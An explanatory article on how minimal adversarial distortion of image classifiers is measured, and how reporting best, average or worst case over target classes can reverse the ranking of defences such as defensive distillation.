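# Best-case, average-case and worst-case reporting of minimal adversarial distortion

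## What minimal adversarial distortion is and how it is estimated

The minimal adversarial distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers use it to measure how well classifiers, mostly of images, withstand deliberate changes to their inputs. A value near zero means that a change too small to see can cause an error. Evaluations usually reduce hundreds or thousands of these values to a few averages, minima or percentages, and two reasonable summaries can rank the same two defences (classifiers trained or modified to resist such changes) in opposite orders.

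A classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel intensities in an image, computes a raw score (called a logit) for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly labelled one but gets a different label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out that such inputs exist for image classifiers, often too close to the original for a person to notice the difference.

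### Measuring the size of a change

Most work measures how close two images are with one of three distances. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any pixel.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with intensities (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Brightening the second pixel by 0.3 and darkening the third by 0.4 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The L0 distance between the two images is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.4. Shifting all four original pixels by 0.25 each would give the same L2 distance, but an L0 distance of 4 and an L∞ distance of 0.25. Which change is smaller depends on the norm used, so a distortion figure means little unless the norm is stated.

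A distortion figure also needs a scale. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one step of an 8-bit pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. Comparing raw figures across data sets is risky. In their tests, an attacker had to change about ten times as many pixels to change the label of an ImageNet photograph as to change that of a handwritten digit from the MNIST set, but the photograph has 114 times as many pixels. None of the three distances matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner take no position on which is best.

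### Targets, budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker may want one particular wrong label or may settle for any. A targeted attack seeks a chosen class t; an untargeted attack accepts every class except the correct one, y. Each goal has its own minimal distortion. Write δ for the change and ‖δ‖ for its size:

D(x, t) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier labels x + δ as t

D(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier labels x + δ as anything but y

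In both definitions x + δ must still be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The two quantities are tied together. The inputs with a wrong label are simply the inputs labelled with the first wrong class, plus those labelled with the second, and so on, so the nearest of them all is the nearest member of whichever group comes closest:

D(x) = the minimum of D(x, t) over all t ≠ y

If a "3" needs a change of 1.1 to be classified as an "8", 1.9 for a "5" and more than 1.9 for any other digit, its untargeted distortion is 1.1. If the classifier already mislabels the input, one of the D(x, t) is zero and so is D(x). This convention matters when comparing papers, because some use a different one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the distance as the smallest change that flips the classifier's current label, right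 or wrong, so a mislabeled input still contributes a positive number to the paper's average.

The identity holds for true minima but may not hold for the distortions that attacks find. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

Many evaluations fix a distortion budget ε, the largest change they allow the attacker, and measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs with D(x) > ε. For example, with five inputs at distances 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.2, robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs, or input and target pairs, on which an attack achieves its goal.

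### How a minimum-norm attack searches

A minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size. The Carlini and Wagner attack is still useful to study because each part of it addresses an obvious difficulty.

The requirement "the classifier labels x + δ as t" is hard to optimise directly: it is either true or false, and gives a search procedure no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore swap it for a penalty f that reaches zero once no other class outscores the target:

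f(x + δ) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of class t, 0)

If the target has a logit of 2 and the leading class has 5, the penalty is 3, and its gradient shows which pixels to move, and in which direction, to bring it down. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a positive constant that sets the exchange rate between staying close and changing the label. (For L2 they use the squared distance.) A rescaled hyperbolic tangent in place of each raw pixel value keeps the result inside the valid range automatically.

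The result depends on c. When c is zero, the best solution is to change nothing. When c is very large, the target label determines the first steps of the search and distance has almost no effect, so the search ends with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and it always succeeded with c above 1 but made larger changes. The attack therefore uses the smallest c found that still produces the target label. It finds this value with a modified binary search over 20 values of c, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each. Carlini and Wagner found that this choice came within 5% of the best result at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

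The other two norms need workarounds because gradient descent works poorly with both. For L0, the attack runs its L2 version, freezes the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification, and repeats until it fails with the remaining pixels. Carlini and Wagner call the resulting set of pixels minimal but possibly not minimum. For L∞, the attack penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

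### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.4, the minimal distortion is at most 1.4, but a closer example may exist in a direction the search never took. Gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, and starting from several random points makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimal distortion. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build this inequality into their definition of an empirical robustness curve.

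The distortion a search finds can be well above the minimum. Carlini and Wagner ran their search on the same MNIST classifier with different penalties. The mean L2 distortion for a randomly chosen target was 4.35 with cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, and 3.47 with the penalty above. Both versions succeeded every time.

In the extreme case, the attack fails outright and the bound is useless. Defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened outputs of a first network, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced much of this drop to numerical rounding. The distilled network's logits were roughly a hundred times larger than usual, so the gradients that most earlier attacks relied on rounded to zero in 32-bit numbers, and the attacks stalled. Adversarial examples still existed at about the same distances as before,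 and the new attack found one for every image. Errors of this kind always make a defence look stronger than it is, because a weak attack overstates both distortion and robust accuracy.

Certification gives a lower bound on the minimal distortion. A verifier tries to prove that no change of size r or less can alter the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) formulates this as minimising the gap between the correct class's score and every other class's score over all inputs within r, and checking that the minimum is above zero. If it is, the minimal distortion exceeds r, and r is a certified radius. If a verifier certifies a radius of 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the minimal distortion lies between those two values.

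Sidibomma (2026) divides verifiers into complete and incomplete ones in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the network is robust at r. An incomplete verifier is faster but less precise, typically because it replaces the network's nonlinear steps with simpler bounds, so it may fail to prove robustness at r even when no adversarial example exists there. Incomplete methods therefore tend to certify a radius below the true distortion, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) measures a method's tightness by the size of the radius it certifies.

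### An exact measurement on a small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the distortions found by good attacks exceed the true minimum, using a network small enough that the minimum could be computed exactly. The network had three layers, fewer than 100 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and it classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They also trained a second version on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. They measured distortion with two distances, L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For each network and distance, they attacked each of 10 test images towards all 9 wrong digits, which makes 90 runs.

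Each run started from the example found by the Carlini and Wagner attack. Reluplex, a complete verifier for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, then checked whether a closer example with the same target label existed. A binary search narrowed the interval between the largest distance known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe until it was under 0.001. Many runs hit the time limit first, and for those Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest unsafe distance found by then.

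| Network and distance | Finished runs (of 90) | Attack's mean, finished runs | Exact mean, finished runs | Attack's mean, all 90 | Smallest known mean, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Standard, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 7.551 | 7.492 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 8.187 | 8.128 |

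For L∞, the exact distances were on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's on both networks. The attack therefore did fairly well on average, but in many runs the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer. In those runs, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. Random restarts did not help much, but one small step towards the exact solution was enough to correct the search. The large errors also clustered. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's across the target classes, so averaging over those classes would not have cancelled the error.

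The columns for all 90 runs mix exact values with upper bounds, so they need more careful interpretation. On the standard network under L∞, the 52 unfinished runs had a mean attack distance of about 0.078 (by subtraction), nearly twice that of the finished runs, so the runs with an exact answer were an easy and unrepresentative subset, at least on that network.

Carlini and colleagues then compared the two networks on the 35 L∞ runs that finished on both. Adversarial training raised the mean minimal distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Using the attack alone would have given a factor of about 4.3, because it overestimated the minimal distortion by a similar proportion on each network. These errors may not match on another defence. In 7 of the 35 runs, adversarial training reduced the minimal distortion, by 12.8% on average.

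### How far exact computation reaches now

That experiment was done when verifiers could handle a few hundred units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes test problems that include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and, in a second track, one with 138 million. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, quickly computes bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose to decide it.

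These figures cover problems that researchers now attempt but can't always solve. Timeouts are an ordinary outcome and score zero. For its problems on vision transformers (a newer network design), the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which a strong attack succeeded at a budget of 1/255 and images that a fast incomplete method could easily certify, then kept 100 of the rest for each network. Neither the attack nor the fast method settles whether the networks are robust on those images, even though the networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

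The competition's task is also easier than finding the minimal distortion. A verifier has to decide whether one input is robust at one budget, whereas locating the minimum to within 0.001 in an interval of 0.2 takes eight such decisions. Researchers are still developing complete methods, such as the one in *FocusBranch* (2026), which handles budgets counted in changed pixels. But the exact problem is NP-hard, and according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers still scale poorly because their running time grows exponentially. The minimal distortions reported for full-size classifiers are therefore nearly always upper bounds from attacks.

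### Where a minimum, a mean or a maximum can enter

Between the classifier and the printed number, an evaluation combines values at up to four points:

- Over changes to one input, it takes a minimum. This is the definition of minimal distortion, and the attack only approximates it.
- Over target classes, it can take the minimum, the mean or the maximum, which give the best, average and worst case from the attacker's side.
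- Over attacks, it can keep the smallest distance that any of them found for the input.
- Over test inputs, it can report the mean, the median or the minimum.

To calculate a "mean untargeted distortion of 1.4", researchers find the size of the smallest change that moves each input into each target class, keep the smallest value across classes, and average these values over inputs. They may also take the minimum over several attacks before averaging.

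Robustness to random noise is a separate measure from best-case, average-case and worst-case distortion, but research on it uses some of the same terms. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses "average-case" for the probability that an input keeps its label under random noise, which involves no averaging over target classes. An input with 99% of its neighbourhood correctly classified and an input with 1% both have an adversarial example nearby, but random noise will rarely change the first one's label. In that literature, "worst-case" refers to the adversarial change itself rather than to the hardest target class.

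For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the random noise an input can tolerate exceeds its minimal adversarial distortion by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The factor arises because random noise is spread over all d directions, so only about 1/√d of its length lies along the direct path to the decision boundary, which an adversarial change follows exactly. For a linear classifier separating 4s from 5s in MNIST, they measured a mean adversarial distortion of 0.08 in L2, against 0.97 for random noise that flipped the label no more than 1% of the time. The ratio is about 12, within the range of roughly 9 to 19 that their theorem gives for images of 784 pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on the curvature of the decision boundary.

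## Best, average and worst case over target classes

A classifier with ten classes gives an attacker nine wrong labels to aim for, and each has its own minimal distortion D(x, t). Carlini and Wagner define three ways of choosing the target:

- Average case: pick the target uniformly at random among the incorrect labels.
- Best case: attack every incorrect class and report the easiest one.
- Worst case: attack every incorrect class and report the hardest one.

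For an input x with correct label y, and a classifier with K classes, the three quantities are:

best(x) = D(x), the untargeted distortion

average(x) = the sum of D(x, t) over all t ≠ y, divided by K − 1

worst(x) = the maximum of D(x, t) over all t ≠ y

Attacking one random target class per image gives a noisy estimate of average(x) for any single image, but the noise largely cancels over a thousand images. With ten classes, this takes a ninth as many attacks as targeting every incorrect class.

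The names are easy to misread because they take the attacker's point of view. The best case is the distortion needed to reach the closest wrong label, where the defence is weakest. The worst case is the largest of the three figures and so the most favourable to the defence. If a classifier's worst case is 2.60, a much smaller change may still produce another wrong label, so the figure does not mean that the classifier withstands every change smaller than 2.60.

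Each case answers a different question about what an attacker can do:

- The best case tells a reader how large a change the attacker needs to change the label at all.
- The average case gives the change needed for an arbitrary label, one that somebody fixed in advance without regard to difficulty.
- The worst case gives the change that is enough for any label the attacker likes.

Which case matters depends on the harm. If a car misclassifies a stop sign, the label it assigns instead hardly matters, so the best case is the relevant figure. An intruder who wants a face-recognition system to accept them as a particular employee needs one specific label, so the best case overstates the danger. For a malware detector with only two labels, all three cases are the same because there is only one possible target class.

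### Measurements on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner measured the three cases on undefended networks for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The ImageNet network was a ready-made Inception v3. The attack succeeded in 100% of runs, and the table gives the mean L2 distortions.

| Network | Images | Best | Average | Worst | Worst ÷ best |
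|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First 1,000 in the test set | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | First 1,000 in the test set | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1,000 correctly classified | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely class) | 6.9 |

The choice of case alone can therefore change the reported figure by a factor of nearly seven. These MNIST figures should not be mixed with those from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties, a separate experiment that gave 1.94 for the best case, 3.47 for the average case (a random target) and 6.03 for the worst case.

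The CIFAR-10 row needs a correction before it is compared with the others, because the network was only 80% accurate. As Carlini and Wagner point out, the best case for such a network is a change of zero on 20% of images. If the first 1,000 images follow that rate, the best-case mean over correctly classified images is about 0.17 / 0.8 = 0.21. The correction has little effect on the average and worst cases. On a misclassified image, a random target has a distance of zero only if it is the label the network already outputs, a one-in-nine chance, and the hardest target is never that label. Ordinary errors therefore lower the best case and widen the apparent gap between the cases. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided this by keeping only images that Inception v3 classified correctly. The effect is negligible on MNIST, where the network was 99.5% accurate.

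The spread also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the mean number of changed pixels rises from 48 for an untargeted attack to 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class, a factor of 108. The corresponding L∞ figures are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01, a factor of only 2.5. One reason is that the untargeted L∞ figure cannot be any lower. Carlini and Wagner round every adversarial image to whole 8-bit intensities, so the smallest possible change is one step, or about 0.004. Three attacks of very different strength all have this same untargeted figure. Their results differ only on a random target, where the crudest attack, a single-step method, succeeded on 2% of images.

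The reported best case depends on the strength of the attack, and a weak attack's best case can exceed a stronger attack's worst case. DeepFool, an older untargeted attack, needed a mean L2 distortion of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while the newer attack needed only 0.51 for the hardest of the nine target labels. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed 0.91, almost as much as the newer attack needed for a random target (0.96).

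### Shortcuts when there are 1,000 classes

The number of targeted attacks needed to find the exact best and worst cases grows with the number of classes. For 1,000 images with 999 wrong labels each, it would be 999,000. Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated both cases on ImageNet by picking 100 target classes at random.

A sample of classes may miss the nearest and farthest ones, so it can overstate the best-case distance and understate the worst-case distance, but never the reverse. The sample contains the nearest class about one time in ten. On average, the nearest class in the sample is the tenth-nearest overall, and the farthest is the tenth-farthest. The size of the resulting error depends on how close together the distances are at each end of the range, which can't be determined from the sample.

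Imperfect attacks add a second error, which can only increase the measured distances. Sampling classes can also only increase the best-case figure, so that figure is still an upper bound on the true minimum. The worst-case figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true maximum, because sampling may miss the hardest class and one poor search among the hundred may inflate the result.

It is also unclear which shortcut produced the ImageNet figures. Carlini and Wagner describe sampling 100 classes in their text, but they label the columns of their results table "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", which are different proxies. The least likely class is the label with the lowest score on the original image. Leaving attack error aside, this class can't be farther away than the farthest class, and an untargeted search can't find anything closer than the true minimum. So these proxies, like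 sampling, tend to understate the range between the best and worst cases.

### Why the second-highest score need not mark the nearest label

Even for a linear classifier, where the distances have a simple formula, the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest wrong label, and the class with the lowest score may not be the farthest.

A linear classifier computes the logit of class i as wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ holds one weight per pixel and bᵢ is a constant. Suppose it currently outputs class ℓ. The gap between the logits of ℓ and another class t closes fastest if x moves in the direction wₜ − w_ℓ, and every unit of L2 distance in that direction closes it by ‖wₜ − w_ℓ‖. Class t therefore draws level with ℓ after a distance of

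(logit of ℓ − logit of t) / ‖wₜ − w_ℓ‖

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that the class with the smallest ratio is the nearest. They describe the numerator as the distance to cover and the denominator as the speed. A class whose score is far behind can still be the easiest target if it catches up quickly.

An invented classifier gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat". For simplicity, the three weight differences are at right angles, so moving towards one wrong label doesn't change the gaps between "cat" and the other wrong labels.

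| Wrong label | Logit | Gap to "cat" | Norm of weight difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Deer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Truck | −1 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

The best case is 1 (deer), the average is 1.5 and the worst case is 2 (dog, the runner-up). An evaluation that used the runner-up for the best case and the lowest-scoring label for the worst case would report a best case (2) larger than its worst case (1.5).

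Without the right angles, the ratio is still exact for the nearest class (ignoring the limits on pixel values), but it is only a lower bound for the other classes, because a third class's score may rise above the target's along the way. For L∞ distances, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences, which can change the order of the classes again.

For a neural network, Melamed and colleagues replace the weights with the gradients of the logits at the original image. Their method, MALT, computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. They compare it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks in which the targeted attacks target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

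Such images are rare, at least among those that affect a benchmark's result. Across nine adversarially robust networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10), measured robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower with MALT than with AutoAttack. Computing the ratio for all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one network where Melamed and colleagues tried it. Ranking by score therefore looks like a decent shortcut for deciding whether any label is reachable within a fixed budget. It may do worse at estimating distances, because a poor choice of target that still succeeds within the budget doesn't change robust accuracy but would raise a mean distortion. These experiments also don't test whether the lowest-scoring class is a good stand-in for the hardest one.

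The linear approximation also seems weakest on difficult images. Melamed and colleagues found that logits usually changed almost linearly along the path to an adversarial example, but less so for one of the photographs on which AutoAttack had failed. They suspect that this curvature is connected to how hard the image is to attack, but leave the question open.

### Which classes are close to which

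The distances between an input and the wrong labels follow patterns, because some classes resemble each other. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) mapped these distances for MNIST in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They attacked each of 10,000 test images towards all nine wrong digits, for 90,000 image-target pairs. Their attack turns pixels fully white, two at a time, choosing pixel pairs that raise the target's score while lowering the total for the other classes. It stops when the network outputs the target or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

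The attack succeeded on 97.05% of the pairs, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.03% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. In a smaller demonstration with one image of each digit and no cap on the changes, the number of pixels the attack had to change varied widely across the 90 pairs, from 2 (0.26%) to 108 (13.78%).

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other classes, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. The distance between two classes therefore depends on the direction, so turning a 1 into an 8 differs in difficulty from turning an 8 into a 1. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the hard pairs needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair.

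Some of this pattern may come from the attack rather than the network. MNIST digits are white on black, so an attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes but never erase them, and 1 and 7 have few strokes. Carlini and Wagner's attacks can also darken pixels. In their demonstration with one image per digit, the hardest change was getting a 7 classified as a 6, although Papernot and colleagues had found 7s easy to get misclassified as other digits. One image per digit is weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to treat the hardest class as a fixed property of the data.

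An attack tends to fail more often on a hard pair and to change more pixels when it succeeds. Papernot and colleagues combine both effects in a "hardness" measure, the area under the curve of average distortion plotted against success rate. They estimate it by running the attack with nine caps on the share of pixels it can change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. If a pair goes from 20% success at an average distortion of 1% to 100% success at an average of 5%, that part of the curve has a mean height of 3% and adds 0.8 × 3% = 2.4% to the pair's hardness.

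They also propose a robustness score for a whole network, which is the minimum of a quick estimate of distance over both inputs and targets. They note that the mean could be used instead and leave the choice to later work.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, repeated the mapping in L2 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 100 images of each digit. They argue that uneven distances are partly inherent in the data, because a horse looks more like a camel than like a lizard, and that a classifier that learned otherwise would be less useful. If that is right, the best case partly measures how similar the most similar classes are. For example, adding a camel class to a data set with horses could lower the best-case distortion of the horse photographs even if the classifier treated every other label as before.

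The worst case has a different weakness, which is that the change may be large enough for people to notice. Papernot and colleagues showed altered digits to volunteers, who named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% above that threshold. Carlini and Wagner identify their L2 change from a 7 to a 6 as one of the few that a person could see. For the hardest targets, the reported distortion may come from an image that no longer clearly shows the original digit.

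### The extra cost of choosing the label in larger images

In Carlini and Wagner's results, the average-case distortion is 1.3 times the best case on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. This increase could mean that forcing a chosen label gets relatively harder as images grow, but the data sets also differ in subject, network and number of classes. More classes alone can widen the range between best and worst case, because the minimum and maximum are then taken over more candidates.

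Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, removed most of these differences by resizing the same images to four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They used three data sets: vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), dishes in 30 classes (Food-30) and AI-generated images in 10 classes, one for each image generator (ResynthDB). At each resolution they trained 16 combinations of network and defence on each data set, and compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust one.

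Their figures are mean squared errors per pixel value, at the level where 90% of attacks succeed. Mean squared error uses the square of the distance, so an error four times as large means twice the L2 distortion. The table therefore gives the square root of the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, which is how many times as much L2 distortion the targeted attack needed.

| Data set and target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
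|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average over targets | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| VegSeed, hardest class | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30, average over targets | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food-30, hardest class | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB, average over targets | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB, hardest class | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

On these networks, a targeted attack needs roughly 1.5 to 2 times the distortion of an untargeted attack on average, and up to about 2.5 times for the hardest class. The hardest class here is a single class for the whole data set, whereas Carlini and Wagner pick the hardest label separately for each image. Suppose one image needs distortions of 1 and 3 for two labels, and another needs 3 and 1. Each label has a mean of 2, but the mean of the per-image maxima is 3. The 2026 figures therefore likely understate the worst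 case in Carlini and Wagner's sense.

The ratio mostly falls as resolution rises, but on ResynthDB it is slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuation, since the distortions at the highest resolution are tiny. It may also be because the most robust network changes between resolutions. On ResynthDB they attacked one network at the two lower resolutions, a second at 256 × 256 and a third, with a different kind of defence, at 400 × 400. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because the same architecture and defence were the most robust at every resolution. There the average ratio falls steadily but modestly, from 1.89 to 1.62.

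They also give a theoretical reason to expect a decline. If every class occupies at least a share V₀ of the space of possible images, covering a chosen class in their proof adds an L2 distance of only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). That is 0.86 for ten equally large classes and 1.48 for a thousand, whatever the number of pixels. A fixed error per pixel corresponds to an L2 distance that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the extra distance shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the total as images get larger.

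The measurements don't follow this mechanism closely. Converted to L2, the untargeted distortion on Food-30 rises from 2.0 at the lowest resolution to 5.2 at the highest, and the average targeted distortion rises from 3.7 to 8.5. The difference grows from 1.7 to 3.2 instead of staying within a constant, although the error per pixel falls throughout. The proof also assumes that images of a class spread fairly evenly through the space, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that each class in their data occupies a region whose volume shrinks at least exponentially as dimensions are added. With realistic values, the corresponding guarantee for untargeted attacks is a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend.

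## Why the three cases can rank defences differently

Suppose three classifiers all label the same photograph correctly, and each has three wrong labels it could output instead. The table gives invented distances from the photograph to each wrong label.

| Classifier | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | **1.0** | 1.1 | 1.2 |
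| B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | **1.4** | 1.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | **2.7** |

Defence A has the highest best case, B the highest average and C the highest worst case. Ranking by best case gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by worst case reverses it. Every distance in the table is exact, so measurement error does not contribute to these differences.

A's three wrong labels are all about equally far away, while C has two very close and one very far. The far one contributes 0.9 to C's average of 1.2. C therefore ranks above A on average distance, even though an attacker can reach two of C's wrong labels with half the change that A's nearest label requires.

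Fixing the attacker's budget doesn't settle the order either. This table counts the wrong labels within reach at four budgets:

| Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

An attacker who needs one randomly drawn label is least likely to succeed against A at a budget of 0.8, against B at 1.5 and against C at 2.0.

### When all three cases agree

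Some pairs of defences can't change places. Call two defences F and G, and suppose that F is at least as far as G from every wrong label on every input:

D_F(x, t) ≥ D_G(x, t) for all x and all t ≠ y

Then F ranks at least as high in all three cases. Raising some numbers in a list without lowering any can't reduce the list's minimum, mean or maximum, so the inequality holds for each input's best, average and worst case. It still holds after taking the mean or median over inputs.

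Therefore, if one case favours F and another favours G, F must be farther for at least one pair of input and label, and G must be farther for at least one other pair. A and B show this on a single input, where A is farther from label 1 and B is farther from labels 2 and 3.

The condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If F's distances are 1, 2 and 3 and G's are 2.5, 0.8 and 1.5, then G is farther from label 1, yet F ranks higher in all three cases. This is because only the sorted distances matter, and F's smallest, middle and largest distances each exceed G's. Even when the best and worst cases agree, the average can give the opposite ranking. Distances of 1, 1 and 3 have a larger minimum and maximum than 0.9, 2.5 and 2.9, but a smaller average (1.67 against 2.1).

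A defence that moves some boundaries away and leaves the rest in place can't do worse than the undefended classifier in any of the three cases. But the ranking of two such defences can depend on the case. For example, if the undefended classifier has distances of 0.5, 1 and 1, one defence might move only the nearest boundary, giving 0.9, 1 and 1, while another moves only the two farther ones, giving 0.5, 2 and 2. The first defence ranks higher in the best case, and the second ranks higher in the average and worst cases.

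Real defences also reduce the distortion needed to reach some labels. Adversarial training did so in a fifth of the exact comparisons by Carlini, Katz and colleagues. Some reductions are likely because classes share boundaries. For example, moving the boundary between 3s and 8s away from the 3s tends to move it closer to the 8s.

### Networks with and without defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner measured all three cases on distilled and undistilled networks of the same design, which allows a direct test of whether the cases agree. Each cell shows the mean distortion without distillation, then with it.

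| Data set and distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

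In five of the six rows, distillation does better in all three cases. The gains on MNIST are small. In L2, they are about 25% for the best and average cases and 12% for the worst. The gains on CIFAR-10 look more impressive, with L2 distances roughly doubling.

Some of that increase may be ordinary variation between networks. *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) gives average-case L2 figures of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56 for the undefended networks in three later CIFAR-10 experiments. The highest is close to the distilled network's 0.60. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100. This setting controls how much the first network's outputs are softened. The correlation between temperature and mean distance to a random target was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not increase the distance.

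The last row of the table is the exception. Taken at face value, it shows that distillation cut the L∞ distance to the nearest wrong label to less than a quarter, while it raised the average-case and worst-case distances by factors of 1.8 and 2. The best case would then reverse the ranking given by the other two, and reporting only the average case would have hidden a serious loss.

But the 0.002 is probably a misprint. Intensities are rounded to 8 bits, so any image that needs a change has a distortion of at least 1/255, or 0.0039. For the mean to round to 0.002, at least 36% of the images would have to need no change because the network already mislabelled them, but the undistilled network mislabelled only about 20%.

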